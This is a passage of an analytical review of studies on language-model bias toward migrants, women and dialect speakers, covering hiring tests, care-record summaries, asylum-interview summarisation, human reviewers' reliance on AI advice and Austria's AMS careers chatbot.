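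The penalty for White American names suggests that prejudice against minorities does not explain all of these differences. Lippens attributes that penalty at least partly to the language of the prompts, since the vacancies and CVs were in Dutch. If any foreign-sounding name in a Dutch text lowered the score by about one point, Turkish names would lose about 0.8 points more and Arab names about 0.5 more. Whatever the cause, a Turkish-Belgian applicant would lose the full 1.75 points.

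Field experiments with human recruiters have found larger gaps. According to a worldwide analysis that Lippens cites, applicants from ethnic minorities receive 29 per cent fewer positive responses than others. The comparison is rough because the names and reference groups differ.

Average scores varied more between individual names than between groups. "Meryem Yüksel" averaged 68.8 points and "Esma Aydin" 63.7. But Lippens used 812 names, with only about 43 ratings each. Given how much the ratings varied, each name's average has a standard error of about two points, so some gaps of this size would appear by chance.

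Newer tests have often found smaller effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models with 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Nemotron 3 Ultra had 29 significant differences, and the other three models had none. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. The choice between rating and ranking applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

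### Turkish names in German CVs

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested German and Turkish names in German by having five models write CVs rather than choose applicants. The models worked from 30 anonymous profiles supplied by a German job-matching company. Each model wrote a CV for every profile under each of 40 names, half German and half Turkish, producing 1,200 CVs per model.

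The researchers then removed the names and personal details, converted job titles to a common form, and trained a simple program to guess from the remaining words which group the original name belonged to. If the models had described people with Turkish names differently, the program should have been right more than half the time.

| Model that wrote the CVs | Correct guesses, German or Turkish name | Correct guesses, female or male name |
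|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.0% | 67.0% |

The gender column shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The program found almost no difference by origin, and its highest accuracy there was 56.6 per cent, for the largest Qwen model. Occasional clues to origin included "Turkish (mother tongue)" and "intercultural exchange".

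This is reassuring for a job centre that uses a model to draft CVs, but only about word choice. The program checked single words, so it could miss differences in how the models combined them. An employer's screening system would also normally receive the applicant's name, and Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a model rates two German CVs differently when they are identical except that one has a Turkish name. Lippens ran this test in Dutch, and a version with current models and German job advertisements would be more relevant to German authorities than any of the American studies.

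### Nationality in simulated immigration decisions

Nationality is a more precise signal than a name, and it can be a legitimate reason for different advice, for example about visas. It might also matter in immigration decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as United States immigration officers and choose between two fictitious applicants, 10,000 times per model. The applicants varied at random in nine ways, including country of origin, occupation, command of English and earlier visits. Hainmueller and Hopkins (2015) had given human participants the same kind of choice.

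Mao and Zhao used the choices to estimate a coefficient *b* for each characteristic. If two applicants are otherwise identical, the probability of choosing the one with that characteristic is 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*)). The table applies this formula to their results. It compares each nationality with Indian applicants, and each language level with fluent English.

| Applicant | Human participants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
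|---|---|---|---|
| From Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| From Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| From Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| From Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| From Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Speaks broken English | 42% | 9% | 13% |
| Uses an interpreter | 30% | 12% | 12% |

The human participants clearly disfavoured Iraqis, whereas GPT-4 slightly favoured them. Most of the models' country effects were small, and more than half were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had significant preferences only for Germany, France and Poland, the three European countries in the test, which suggests a mild bias towards Europeans.

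Language mattered far more. The human participants answered less consistently than the models, which pulls all the human percentages towards 50, so comparing the relative effects of the characteristics is fairer than comparing the columns directly. For the human participants, the advantage of being a doctor instead of a janitor was more than twice as large as the disadvantage of broken English (0.74 against 0.33). For GPT-3.5, the advantage was smaller than the disadvantage (1.95 against 2.34). So even without a strong nationality bias, the model would have turned away many people from countries where few speak English.

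Mao and Zhao also asked the models to rank the countries and give reasons. Both models praised Germany and France for their economies and education, and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. GPT-4's choices had not reflected such suspicion. Asking a model to rank countries may invite stereotypes, but an official could ask something similar when seeking background on a case. A model that passes a test of its decisions could then still introduce the stereotype into the official's notes.

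### German dialects are not a migration background

That experiment mentioned "broken English" in a profile, but a chatbot receives a person's own sentences, and how people write also affects what models infer about them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) showed this with 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, from Bavarian to North Frisian. Each text was paired with a standard German version with the same content.

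Researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini, the same text in dialect and in standard German, with one version attributed to "Writer A" and the other to "Writer B", in either order. In one task, the models assigned adjectives such as "educated" or "careless" to the two writers. In another, they made recommendations such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that 75 of 100 decisions followed the stereotype.

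All ten models showed significant bias against dialect speakers in both tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, consistently gave dialect speakers jobs that require less education. People in Germany tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in the adjective task the models associated them with being unfriendly.

Replacing the sample texts with a label such as "writes in Bavarian dialect" made the bias stronger. Earlier tests on race, by contrast, had found less bias when the question was explicit. Perhaps developers train models to avoid explicit statements about race but pay little attention to dialect.

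These results are not direct evidence about migrants. More than 40 per cent of Germans speak a regional dialect, and the stereotypes in the test come from research on how people see dialect speakers. A Syrian engineer who mixes up German articles is not speaking a dialect. The results do show that a model can judge two writers differently when only the form of their text differs, and this may also apply to people learning German. A model could judge learners' mistakes more or less favourably than dialect, and finding out would require a separate test.

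### Dutch street language and names

*Straattaal* ("street language"), a variety of Dutch, connects non-standard language with migration more directly. It emerged in cities among migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles, and includes words such as *doekoe* for money and *osso* for house. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of Straattaal and standard Dutch words and had them assign each word to one of two people, such as Mohamed or Thomas.

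On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 (about 94 per cent of words followed the stereotype), GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3 30B scored 0.05. The 83 human participants made the same strong association in a separate test, and those who used Straattaal did not differ significantly from those who did not.

The association is partly accurate, given the variety's origins, and does no harm on its own. It becomes a problem if the model also rates people who use such words more negatively. The human participants rated Straattaal about 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale. If a model makes both associations, a teenager's message to a youth welfare office could both reveal a probable family history and lead the model to rate the writer lower. Oldenhof and colleagues did not test decisions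 about people.

### Worse answers for non-standard English

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with questions in several varieties of English. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in the less prestigious varieties, and typing errors widened the gap.

Their review also describes an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on varieties including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. Native speakers found that answers to prompts in these varieties contained more stereotypes and were more condescending. This experiment is more relevant to migration, because a Nigerian nurse in London may well write to an office in Nigerian English.

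Harvey and colleagues warn that some tests of dialect bias measure something else. A widely used collection pairs tweets in African American English with versions in standard English. In more than 10 per cent of the pairs, the original tweet contains more swear words, so a model may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. The German study largely avoids this problem by using Wikipedia articles, but few people write to a job centre in that style. Someone writing in a second language, on a phone and in a hurry, may combine unusual grammar with typing errors, the combination that made Rufus perform worst. Testing a municipality's chatbot would show whether it has the same weakness.

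### The language of the conversation

Bias can also depend on the language people use with a model. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. For each post, the model chose ten times between a version that fits a stereotype and one with the other group in its place. If it chose the stereotype *X* times, the score is |*X* − 5| / 5, so eight stereotyped choices give 0.6.

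German had the highest average scores of the four languages for race (0.323) and religion (0.350). The English averages were 0.245 and 0.257. It would be easy to conclude that models are most prejudiced in German, but the score does not support this, for three reasons:

- Two stereotyped choices out of ten also give 0.6. The score measures how one-sided the choices are, in either direction.
- Choosing at random would produce an average of 0.246. In German, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 0.23 and 0.28, close to this figure. The high averages come from three small open models, which scored between 0.37 and 0.46.
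- The German posts are not translations of the English ones. They may simply describe clearer situations, which would make any model answer more consistently.

The groups were White and Black people, and Christians and Muslims. Many Muslims in Germany have a family history of migration, but the test would not cover Polish or Ukrainian migrants. The audit gives a reason to test models in German but supports little else.

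*StereoTales* offers stronger evidence that the language matters, because native speakers translated the same prompts into all ten languages. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. A stereotype about immigrants recurred across Western European languages, while the one about poorly educated Latin Americans was typical of English. The study did not include German. Le Jeune and colleagues found that French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, so German may resemble them, but an English test cannot establish which stereotypes models produce in German.

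### Being a woman and a refugee

A female refugee could face both penalties. Sorokovikova and colleagues combined the labels with the highest average salary suggestions into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate received significantly higher suggestions in 35 of 40 comparisons.

This shows that the labels can add up to a consistent disadvantage. It does not show that being a woman makes the refugee penalty larger, because sex, ethnicity and migration label all changed together. To find out, researchers need four versions of the same person, covering both sexes with and without the second characteristic. Lippens has these for names. Relative to men with Dutch names, his estimates are:

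| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch names | 0 | +0.61 |
| Turkish names | −0.86 | −2.03 |

A Turkish name lowered men's ratings by 0.86 points and women's by 2.64 (from +0.61 to −2.03). The difference of 1.78 points is an additional penalty for Turkish women that separate tests of gender and origin would not detect. A gender test would have found no problem because the model rated women and men about equally across all groups.

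The same additional penalty was not confirmed for the other groups. Women with Eastern European and Black American names also seemed to lose extra points, but these results were no longer significant after correction. Recent research on human employers has often found that minority men face more discrimination than minority women. The experiment with five leading models described earlier also found a disadvantage for Black men, although women had an advantage. No general rule about combined effects fits all these results, so an authority would have to test the combinations common among its own clients.

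### Children of immigrants

Very little of this evidence concerns people born in the country to immigrant parents. "Expatriate", "migrant" and "refugee" all describe people who moved. The applicants in the immigration experiment were still trying to enter the United States. None of these descriptions fits a citizen born in Germany to Turkish parents. More than two in five people with a Turkish immigration history were born in Germany.

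The tests with names come closest to showing how models treat migrants' descendants. Lippens's applicants were all Belgian citizens, and many real people with such CVs would be the children or grandchildren of immigrants. But the CVs did not say where the applicants were born, so the model could also have treated them as immigrants who had become citizens. The Dutch words in the Straattaal study are typical of young people who grew up in the Netherlands, but the study measured only their association with names.

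A better test would add a birthplace. Suppose a job centre's system receives three versions of a profile with the same German school certificate and work history. In the first, the applicant is Paul Krüger, born in Cologne. In the second, he is Emre Demir, also born in Cologne. In the third, Emre Demir was born in Ankara and came to Germany at age five. Comparing the system's responses to the first two would show how much the name disadvantages someone who has never migrated. Comparing the last two would show whether the model treats migration itself as a disadvantage, even when it happened before the person started school.

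## Summaries of care records and the staff who rely on them

The tests described so far mostly used invented people and short prompts. In social care, a model may summarise a real person's file, and staff may then read the summary instead of the file. A matched-pair test with English care records found that one model understated women's needs and another did not. The experiments that come closest to showing whether staff would notice and correct such a difference concern recruitment, teachers and the police.

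### Real records in two versions

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, began with the records that a London local authority kept on 3,046 older people between 2010 and 2020. When social workers there assess someone, they write a "pen portrait", a free-text description of the person's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not make sense with the gender reversed, for example because they mentioned a mastectomy. Rickman also removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence.

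Llama 3, an open model from Meta, corrected the typing errors and then produced a second version of each portrait with the gender changed. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith in a one-bedroom flat became Mr Smith, with the same age and home. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. The people's average age was 82.5.

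Four open models then summarised both versions: BART and T5, from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Each model summarised each version six times, once under each of five length limits and once without a limit. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from Rickman's university, LSE, gives 29,616 as the number of pairs, which is double the correct figure.

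### How Gemma's summaries differed

Rickman first measured sentiment, or how positive or negative the wording is, with two existing programs. SiEBERT classifies each sentence as positive (1) or negative (0). Regard, designed to detect bias against social groups, gives a score between 0 and 1. Rickman rejected a third program because it scored the original portraits differently depending on the person's gender, so it would have found bias in the summaries even if there were none.

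The table shows the average score for women minus the average for men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The last column gives the number of individual words that a model used significantly more often for one gender.

| Model | SiEBERT | Regard | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.042* | +0.007* | 34 |
| BART | +0.009* | −0.004 | 21 |
| T5 | −0.010* | −0.005* | 2 |
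| Llama 3 | −0.006 | −0.002 | 0 |

Gemma's summaries were more positive about women on both measures. SiEBERT classified about four more sentences in every hundred as positive in the summaries about women. These scores are a crude guide, because SiEBERT was trained on material such as reviews and tweets, and the two programs' scores for the summaries correlated at only 0.09. The scores show that the summaries differ but don't identify how.

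Rickman therefore also counted words by theme. Gemma used 4.7 per cent more terms for physical health in the summaries about men than in those about women (15,065 against 14,391). It also used 8.1 per cent more terms for mental health and 9.9 per cent more for physical appearance in the summaries about men. Llama 3's counts for the same three themes differed by less than 1 per cent between men and women.

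The theme test treats every word as a separate observation, but a summary that mentions dementia once will often mention it again, so the test's p-values are probably too small. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. The same method found no significant difference for Llama 3, which also chooses its words partly at random. When Rickman repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes, Gemma again wrote more about men's health and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference.

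For single words, Rickman counted a difference only if two separate statistical tests confirmed it. These are some of the words that passed for Gemma, which wrote 3,702 summaries about each gender:

| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
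| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The largest difference was in how often the word "text" appeared, and it explains much of the rest. Gemma more often began a woman's summary by saying that the text describes her care needs, whereas a man's summary more often went straight to the needs themselves. Under a tight length limit, such an opening leaves less room for the needs. Gemma also used "able" more often for men, so it tended to be more direct about what a man could and could not do, rather than simply making men sound worse.

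In one pair, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From otherwise identical notes about a woman, it wrote that she lived alone and continued, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager would learn from the first sentence that nobody is helping the man, whereas the second suggests that the woman doesn't need help. Rickman quotes only single sentences, so a detail missing from one may appear elsewhere in the same summary. The counts across all summaries are better evidence of a pattern.

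The model could have produced such gaps by inventing illnesses for men or by leaving out women's. To check for invention, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were not in the original record. Such terms appeared only 18 times across the four models, 11 times about women and 7 about men, so invention cannot explain the gap. Gemma had mostly left out details about women or made them vaguer. In another pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred only to "subsequent health complications".

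### Why harsher wording can help men

Authorities allocate social care according to need, so descriptions such as "unable" and "complex medical history", which would count against someone in a job application, are reasons to provide help. If two referrals arrive on the same morning and only one mentions poor mobility, the person it describes is likely to get the earlier visit. More positive wording about women can therefore lead to less care for them, which would be an allocative harm.

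A man may still have reason to object to how Gemma described him. In one pair, it described the man as "a disabled individual" and the woman as "a wheelchair user". Many people would find the second description more respectful, and it is more precise. So the same summary could describe a man more crudely and give him a better chance of support. A sentiment score cannot show which gender is worse off, because that depends on how staff use the text.

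Statistical significance is a poor guide to harm in a single case. BART, the older Meta model, used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in one summary it added that a woman kept making unwise decisions about her care, and the man's version had no such statement. A social worker could read that as a reason to question her judgement.

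### From wording to a care decision

Rickman did not test whether any care decision changed, and the study contains no data on visits, hours of care or budgets. A social worker normally visits the person, which can correct a misleading summary, but Rickman considers it optimistic to expect a visit to remove the effect entirely. That is reasonable, since the summary may already have influenced how soon the visit takes place.

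It also cannot show how many people such summaries affect. According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. A council whose supplier uses Llama 3 might not have this problem, though Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

The portraits were short because longer ones exceeded the memory of the computer allowed to hold the data. Real care records can cover decades, and a model summarising a hundred pages could leave out much more. Rickman doubts that length alone would change the gendered wording.

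The study did not examine migration background. Social workers had recorded 69 per cent of the people as white British, and Rickman found that including ethnicity in the calculation barely changed the results for gender. But the study did not change a person's origin and compare the summaries, which would be easy to do by replacing "Mrs Smith" with "Mrs Yıldız" in the same portraits. Rickman recommends testing for ethnicity and other protected characteristics too.

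Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025) reports that Google told reporters its teams would examine the findings. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* adds that Gemma was by then in its third generation and that Google does not intend it for medical use. The version Rickman tested, with 7 billion parameters and dating from early 2024, is now very old, but that doesn't establish that later versions are better. In the hiring tests described earlier, one OpenAI model favoured men and its successor favoured women, so a bias can change direction between versions. Rickman published the code and the invented case notes, so anyone with access to a current model can repeat the test on it.

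The second point is weaker because anyone can download Gemma and build it into a product. A council may not know that its care software contains a model whose developer advises against medical use.

### Tools that write the notes

Rickman tested summaries of existing notes, but many councils now use tools that write the notes. A social worker records a visit, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a case note or draft assessment. The social worker is supposed to correct the draft before saving it in the official record. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* describes a London borough that uses such a tool for care visits, partly because new demand for care there had risen by about 14 per cent.

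*Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies how AI affects society. The institute carried out 39 interviews across 17 authorities, mostly with social workers who use such tools, and published the results in February 2026.

The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Parker reports that social workers spend only about a fifth of their week in direct contact with the people they support, and paperwork is a large part of the reason. In a webinar by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway Council reported that staff piloting an AI transcription tool saved up to nine hours a week on administration (*What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*). The council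 later trained 1,100 people, about 300 of whom use the tool regularly, and it requires staff to edit every note.

Interviewees described some serious errors. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the passage. Other mistakes reached the official record, including wrong names and, in a child's file, a conversation about a cat.

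Interviewees generally accepted responsibility for checking the drafts but disagreed about what this involves. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS audience that some people skim a draft for two minutes, while others go through it line by line and save no time. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several people had seen errors in their colleagues'. Some of them may have left errors without noticing.

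These interviews cannot provide an error rate, and they don't compare the tools with notes written by hand. Parker accepts that an AI draft may be as good as the notes of an overworked social worker, or better. But councils rarely collect the evidence to settle this, because most evaluations measure time. One manager wanted to find out whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. If a council uses the saved time for extra visits, its staff will have less of that time to check the drafts.

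A social worker who took part in a conversation can catch an invented symptom in the summary, because they know, for example, whether the client mentioned suicide. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot, because each summary can be accurate in what it includes.

Transcription poses an additional risk for people with a migration background. Bruff cited academic evidence that it can work less well for people with certain accents and for those whose first language is not English. If the software misses part of what a Ukrainian mother says about her son's asthma, the language model never receives that information and the note leaves it out, however fairly the model treats Ukrainians. A matched-pair test that changes only a name in a written text could not detect this loss, because it happens before any written text exists.

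The public appears to accept these tools mainly if a person checks the result. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, randomly assigned carers in England to one of three descriptions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every question when no check was mentioned. With a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. The experiment did not test how well the check works.

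### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has tested AI summaries in asylum cases, where the people described are all migrants. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who decides the claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university researcher, reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

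The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares officials who had the summaries with colleagues who did not. The two pilot phases in 2024 produced data on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on the transcript.

Specialists read every summary before officials received it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Some 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. That figure appears to represent only six people, because just 26 officials answered the evaluation's survey.

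The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This evidence is limited because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the pilot could not show whether officials would have noticed the faults themselves. Checking the summaries would also have been laborious, because the designers had left out references to where in the transcript each statement came from to keep the pilot technically simple.

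The evaluation reports one comparison on bias, which found that outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between cases with and without the tool. There were too few cases to test other groups fully. Even this comparison could probably detect only a very large effect. If that nationality made up 30 per cent of cases, it would account for about 100 decisions with the tool and 29 without. With half of all claims succeeding, chance could then produce a gap of about 20 percentage points.

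The evaluation describes no matched-pair test. The Home Office could run one without affecting any real claim, by changing the applicant's nationality or gender in old transcripts and comparing the summaries. This would not work for every transcript, because a claim often depends on conditions in a particular country. But a summary should not leave out a date or an injury because the applicant is Eritrean rather than Iranian, and a date can matter when an official judges whether an account is consistent.

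Applicants have little chance of finding such an omission. According to a legal opinion quoted by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, the Home Office does not share the output with applicants and, as the opinion's writers understand it, does not tell them that it will use AI.

Sources differ on whether the tool is in use. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* reproduces a government answer, given after the evaluation came out, that the tool was not yet in operational use. Alsherif and Deen wrote in June 2026 that the Home Office was using it. Both can be true if the Home Office rolled out the tool in between.

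### Reviewers who adopt a bias

Authorities often cite human review as a safeguard, and the Home Office stresses that its tool cannot make a decision on its own. The officials the department interviewed also felt that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. An experiment on hiring shows why such impressions are unreliable evidence.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations of high and low status. The researchers used names and membership of affinity groups to signal that applicants were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and they controlled the quality of the résumés. Some participants worked alone, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI system that the researchers had programmed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one group. The experiment covered 1,526 screening scenarios.

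HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people who worked alone or with neutral AI recommendations chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people shifted towards whichever group the recommendations favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90 per cent of the time, so their decisions were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. This held whether the bias favoured White or non-White applicants, which suggests that participants were following the system rather than their own preferences.

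Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct such biases. The result for severe bias may exaggerate the risk from current models, because most recent hiring tests found gaps of only a few percentage points. The moderate-bias condition is probably closer to practice, and people followed the bias there too. The experiment also concerned race in the United States, and reviewers had little reason to overrule the system because the résumés were of comparable quality.

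That last feature makes the result more relevant to social care, where many decisions are also close. When two people have similar needs and a day centre has one place, a slight difference in wording can decide who gets it, as it can with borderline job applicants.

### Reviewers who follow advice selectively

In other experiments, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

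A follow-up with Dutch civil servants did not find this selective pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many with a migration background, of fraud. The scandal may have made the participants more alert to discrimination. It is therefore not established that civil servants in general follow advice selectively.

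Dutch police officers were selective in a different way. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where or how to police. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition could help officers with good judgement reject faulty recommendations, but it could also lead prejudiced officers to reject fair ones.

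Reviewers can create a bias that the software does not have if they correct its errors more often for one group than for another. Suppose a system wrongly labels 10 in every 100 jobseekers "low prospects", both among people with a migration background and among those without. If advisers accept 8 of the 10 wrong labels for people with a migration background and 5 of the 10 for those without, the final error rates are 8 and 5 per cent, a difference that an audit of the software alone would miss.

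These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues. People in the teacher experiments were given evidence against the prediction, so they had reason to reject it and could act on that reason in some cases but not others. People in the hiring experiment had no clear reason to prefer either applicant, so they relied on the recommendation.

Training might reduce the problem. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) suggests that companies include tests of unconscious associations in hiring training. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, warns against placing all the responsibility on the people who use these systems, since the developers also know the risks.

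### What a reader of summaries can notice

None of these experiments gave social workers a biased care summary, so applying their results to Gemma requires some caution. A summary may be harder to correct than a recommendation. Someone who disagrees with a recommendation to hire Paul can reread Anna's résumé. A care manager who reads that a woman is "independent" sees no sign that anything is missing, and checking the full record would take up the time the summary was meant to save.

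A social worker who conducted the interview can compare a draft with their own memory, but a colleague who takes over the case two years later has only the record. It is therefore better to check for errors at the time of writing. Some of the interviewed social workers spent two minutes on this check.

On this evidence, human review removes some gross errors, such as the invented suicidal thoughts, but probably leaves most subtle bias in wording uncorrected. Review can also add to the bias when staff accept unfavourable statements more readily about some groups than about others. How often each happens in a care department is unknown. Researchers could measure this by randomly giving care managers either the male or the female version of a Gemma summary and asking how many hours of support they would recommend.

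Even a careful reader would struggle to detect the bias during ordinary work. At the rates in Gemma's summaries, a social worker who read 50 summaries about women and 50 about men would see the word "complex" once or twice for the women and two or three times for the men. The people described would also have different illnesses, so the social worker could reasonably assume that the men were in worse health.

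## An Austrian careers chatbot that advised women and men differently

On 3 January 2024 the AMS, Austria's public employment service, launched the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot that answers users without staff reviewing its answers. Within days, users found that it recommended different jobs to women and men. Members of two opposition parties sent written questions to the labour minister, whose replies describe the system, its faults and its repair in unusual detail.

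### What the AMS launched

The chatbot answers questions about occupations, training and pay in whatever language the user writes. Previdelli (2024), in *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers*, reported that the AMS expected 15,000 enquiries a month and hoped to reduce its advisers' workload and reach workers from outside the EU whom Austrian employers need. The chatbot carried a notice that even machines can make mistakes.

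According to the minister, Kocher (2024), the AMS ordered a trial version of the software in April 2023 from a company called GoodGuys and asked no other firm for an offer, because GoodGuys had already used the method elsewhere, for example in tourism. The first of the parliamentary questions, *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI* (Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits, 2024), cites a press report that the city of Basel used the same software to guide tourists to sights and restaurants. A gender bias could easily go unnoticed there, since women and men need the same directions.

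### One question, two answers

The parliamentary question includes screenshots of the chatbot's answers to a woman and a man, each with a child and two completed apprenticeships.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Her apprenticeships and an interest in people, children and communication | His apprenticeships, his age (27) and his experience "as a man with a child" |
| Jobs suggested | Inclusive education, social education, massage | Mechatronics, electrical engineering, warehouse logistics, food sales |

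The answers are clear in the parliament's scan, but the questions above them are only partly legible. The legible words are the same except for gender. Both users say that they have a child and have completed two apprenticeships, and ask which jobs the chatbot recommends. The chatbot's reply to the man gives his age as 27. The woman's age is illegible, so the scan is not proof that the two questions were identical, although Lindner and colleagues write that women and men with the same qualifications got different answers. A difference in age would be unlikely to explain why the chatbot recommended massage to one and mechatronics to the other.

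The legible part of the woman's question doesn't mention an interest in children. The chatbot seems to have inferred one from the fact that she was a mother, but it did not infer the same about the man, who also had a child. Neither user named the trade they had learned, which would have been the most useful information. With so little information, the model could easily rely on gender, as models relied on migration labels when users asked what salary to request.

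*Erfahrungen aus dem AMSÖ-Workshop „KI in der Bildungs- und Berufsberatung“* (Nemeth and Steiner, 2024) includes a more detailed query from a workshop for careers advisers. The user was good with their hands, interested in computers, sociable, sporty and good at presenting. The chatbot suggested electronics, IT service, mechatronics and media work, and gave a reason for each group of jobs. The user did not state a gender, so the example cannot show whether a woman and a man with these skills would have got the same list.

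A single pair of answers is also weak evidence of how often the chatbot was biased. Suppose an unbiased chatbot suggests technical jobs in half of its answers, whoever asks. In a quarter of pairs, the man would get a technical suggestion and the woman would not, just by chance. Someone who tried ten pairs would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair to publish.

Other published examples show the same pattern. *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?* (Prietl, 2024) cites a press report in which the chatbot recommended health or creative work to a 25-year-old woman with a school-leaving certificate, and technical and commercial work to a man of the same age and qualification. In a speech recorded by the Austrian Parliament, a member of its upper house complained that the chatbot told a young woman to study philosophy or design and a man to go into technology. These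 examples have the same weakness as the first pair, because critics chose them too. The AMS's own staff noticed the problem before the launch, which is better evidence.

### Sexual orientation, HIV and migration

Lindner and colleagues also show the chatbot's answer to a gay man. It recommended design or fashion and named jobs such as photographer and graphic designer. These suggestions were supposedly based on his training, interests and abilities, but they write that he had given no details of his interests or previous work.

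Another user said they were living with HIV. The chatbot correctly replied that people with HIV have a right to take part equally in working life. But it also suggested software development, especially for someone with experience of screen readers, and advised that the employer might need to provide assistive technology. Screen readers read text aloud for people who are blind or have poor sight, and HIV does not normally create a need for them. The answer refers to "the provided sources", so the search may have found pages on disability in general, which the model then applied to HIV.

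The complaint about migration has less support. Lindner and colleagues write that numerous examples showed prejudice based on migration history and names, but they include none. Kocher's answer supports the complaint indirectly by listing biases that the AMS had recorded and reduced by 19 January, including references to nationality and ethnic origin, and links between a person's country of origin and their skills. It remains unknown, for instance, what the chatbot would have told a Syrian electrician or whether it reacted to Turkish surnames.

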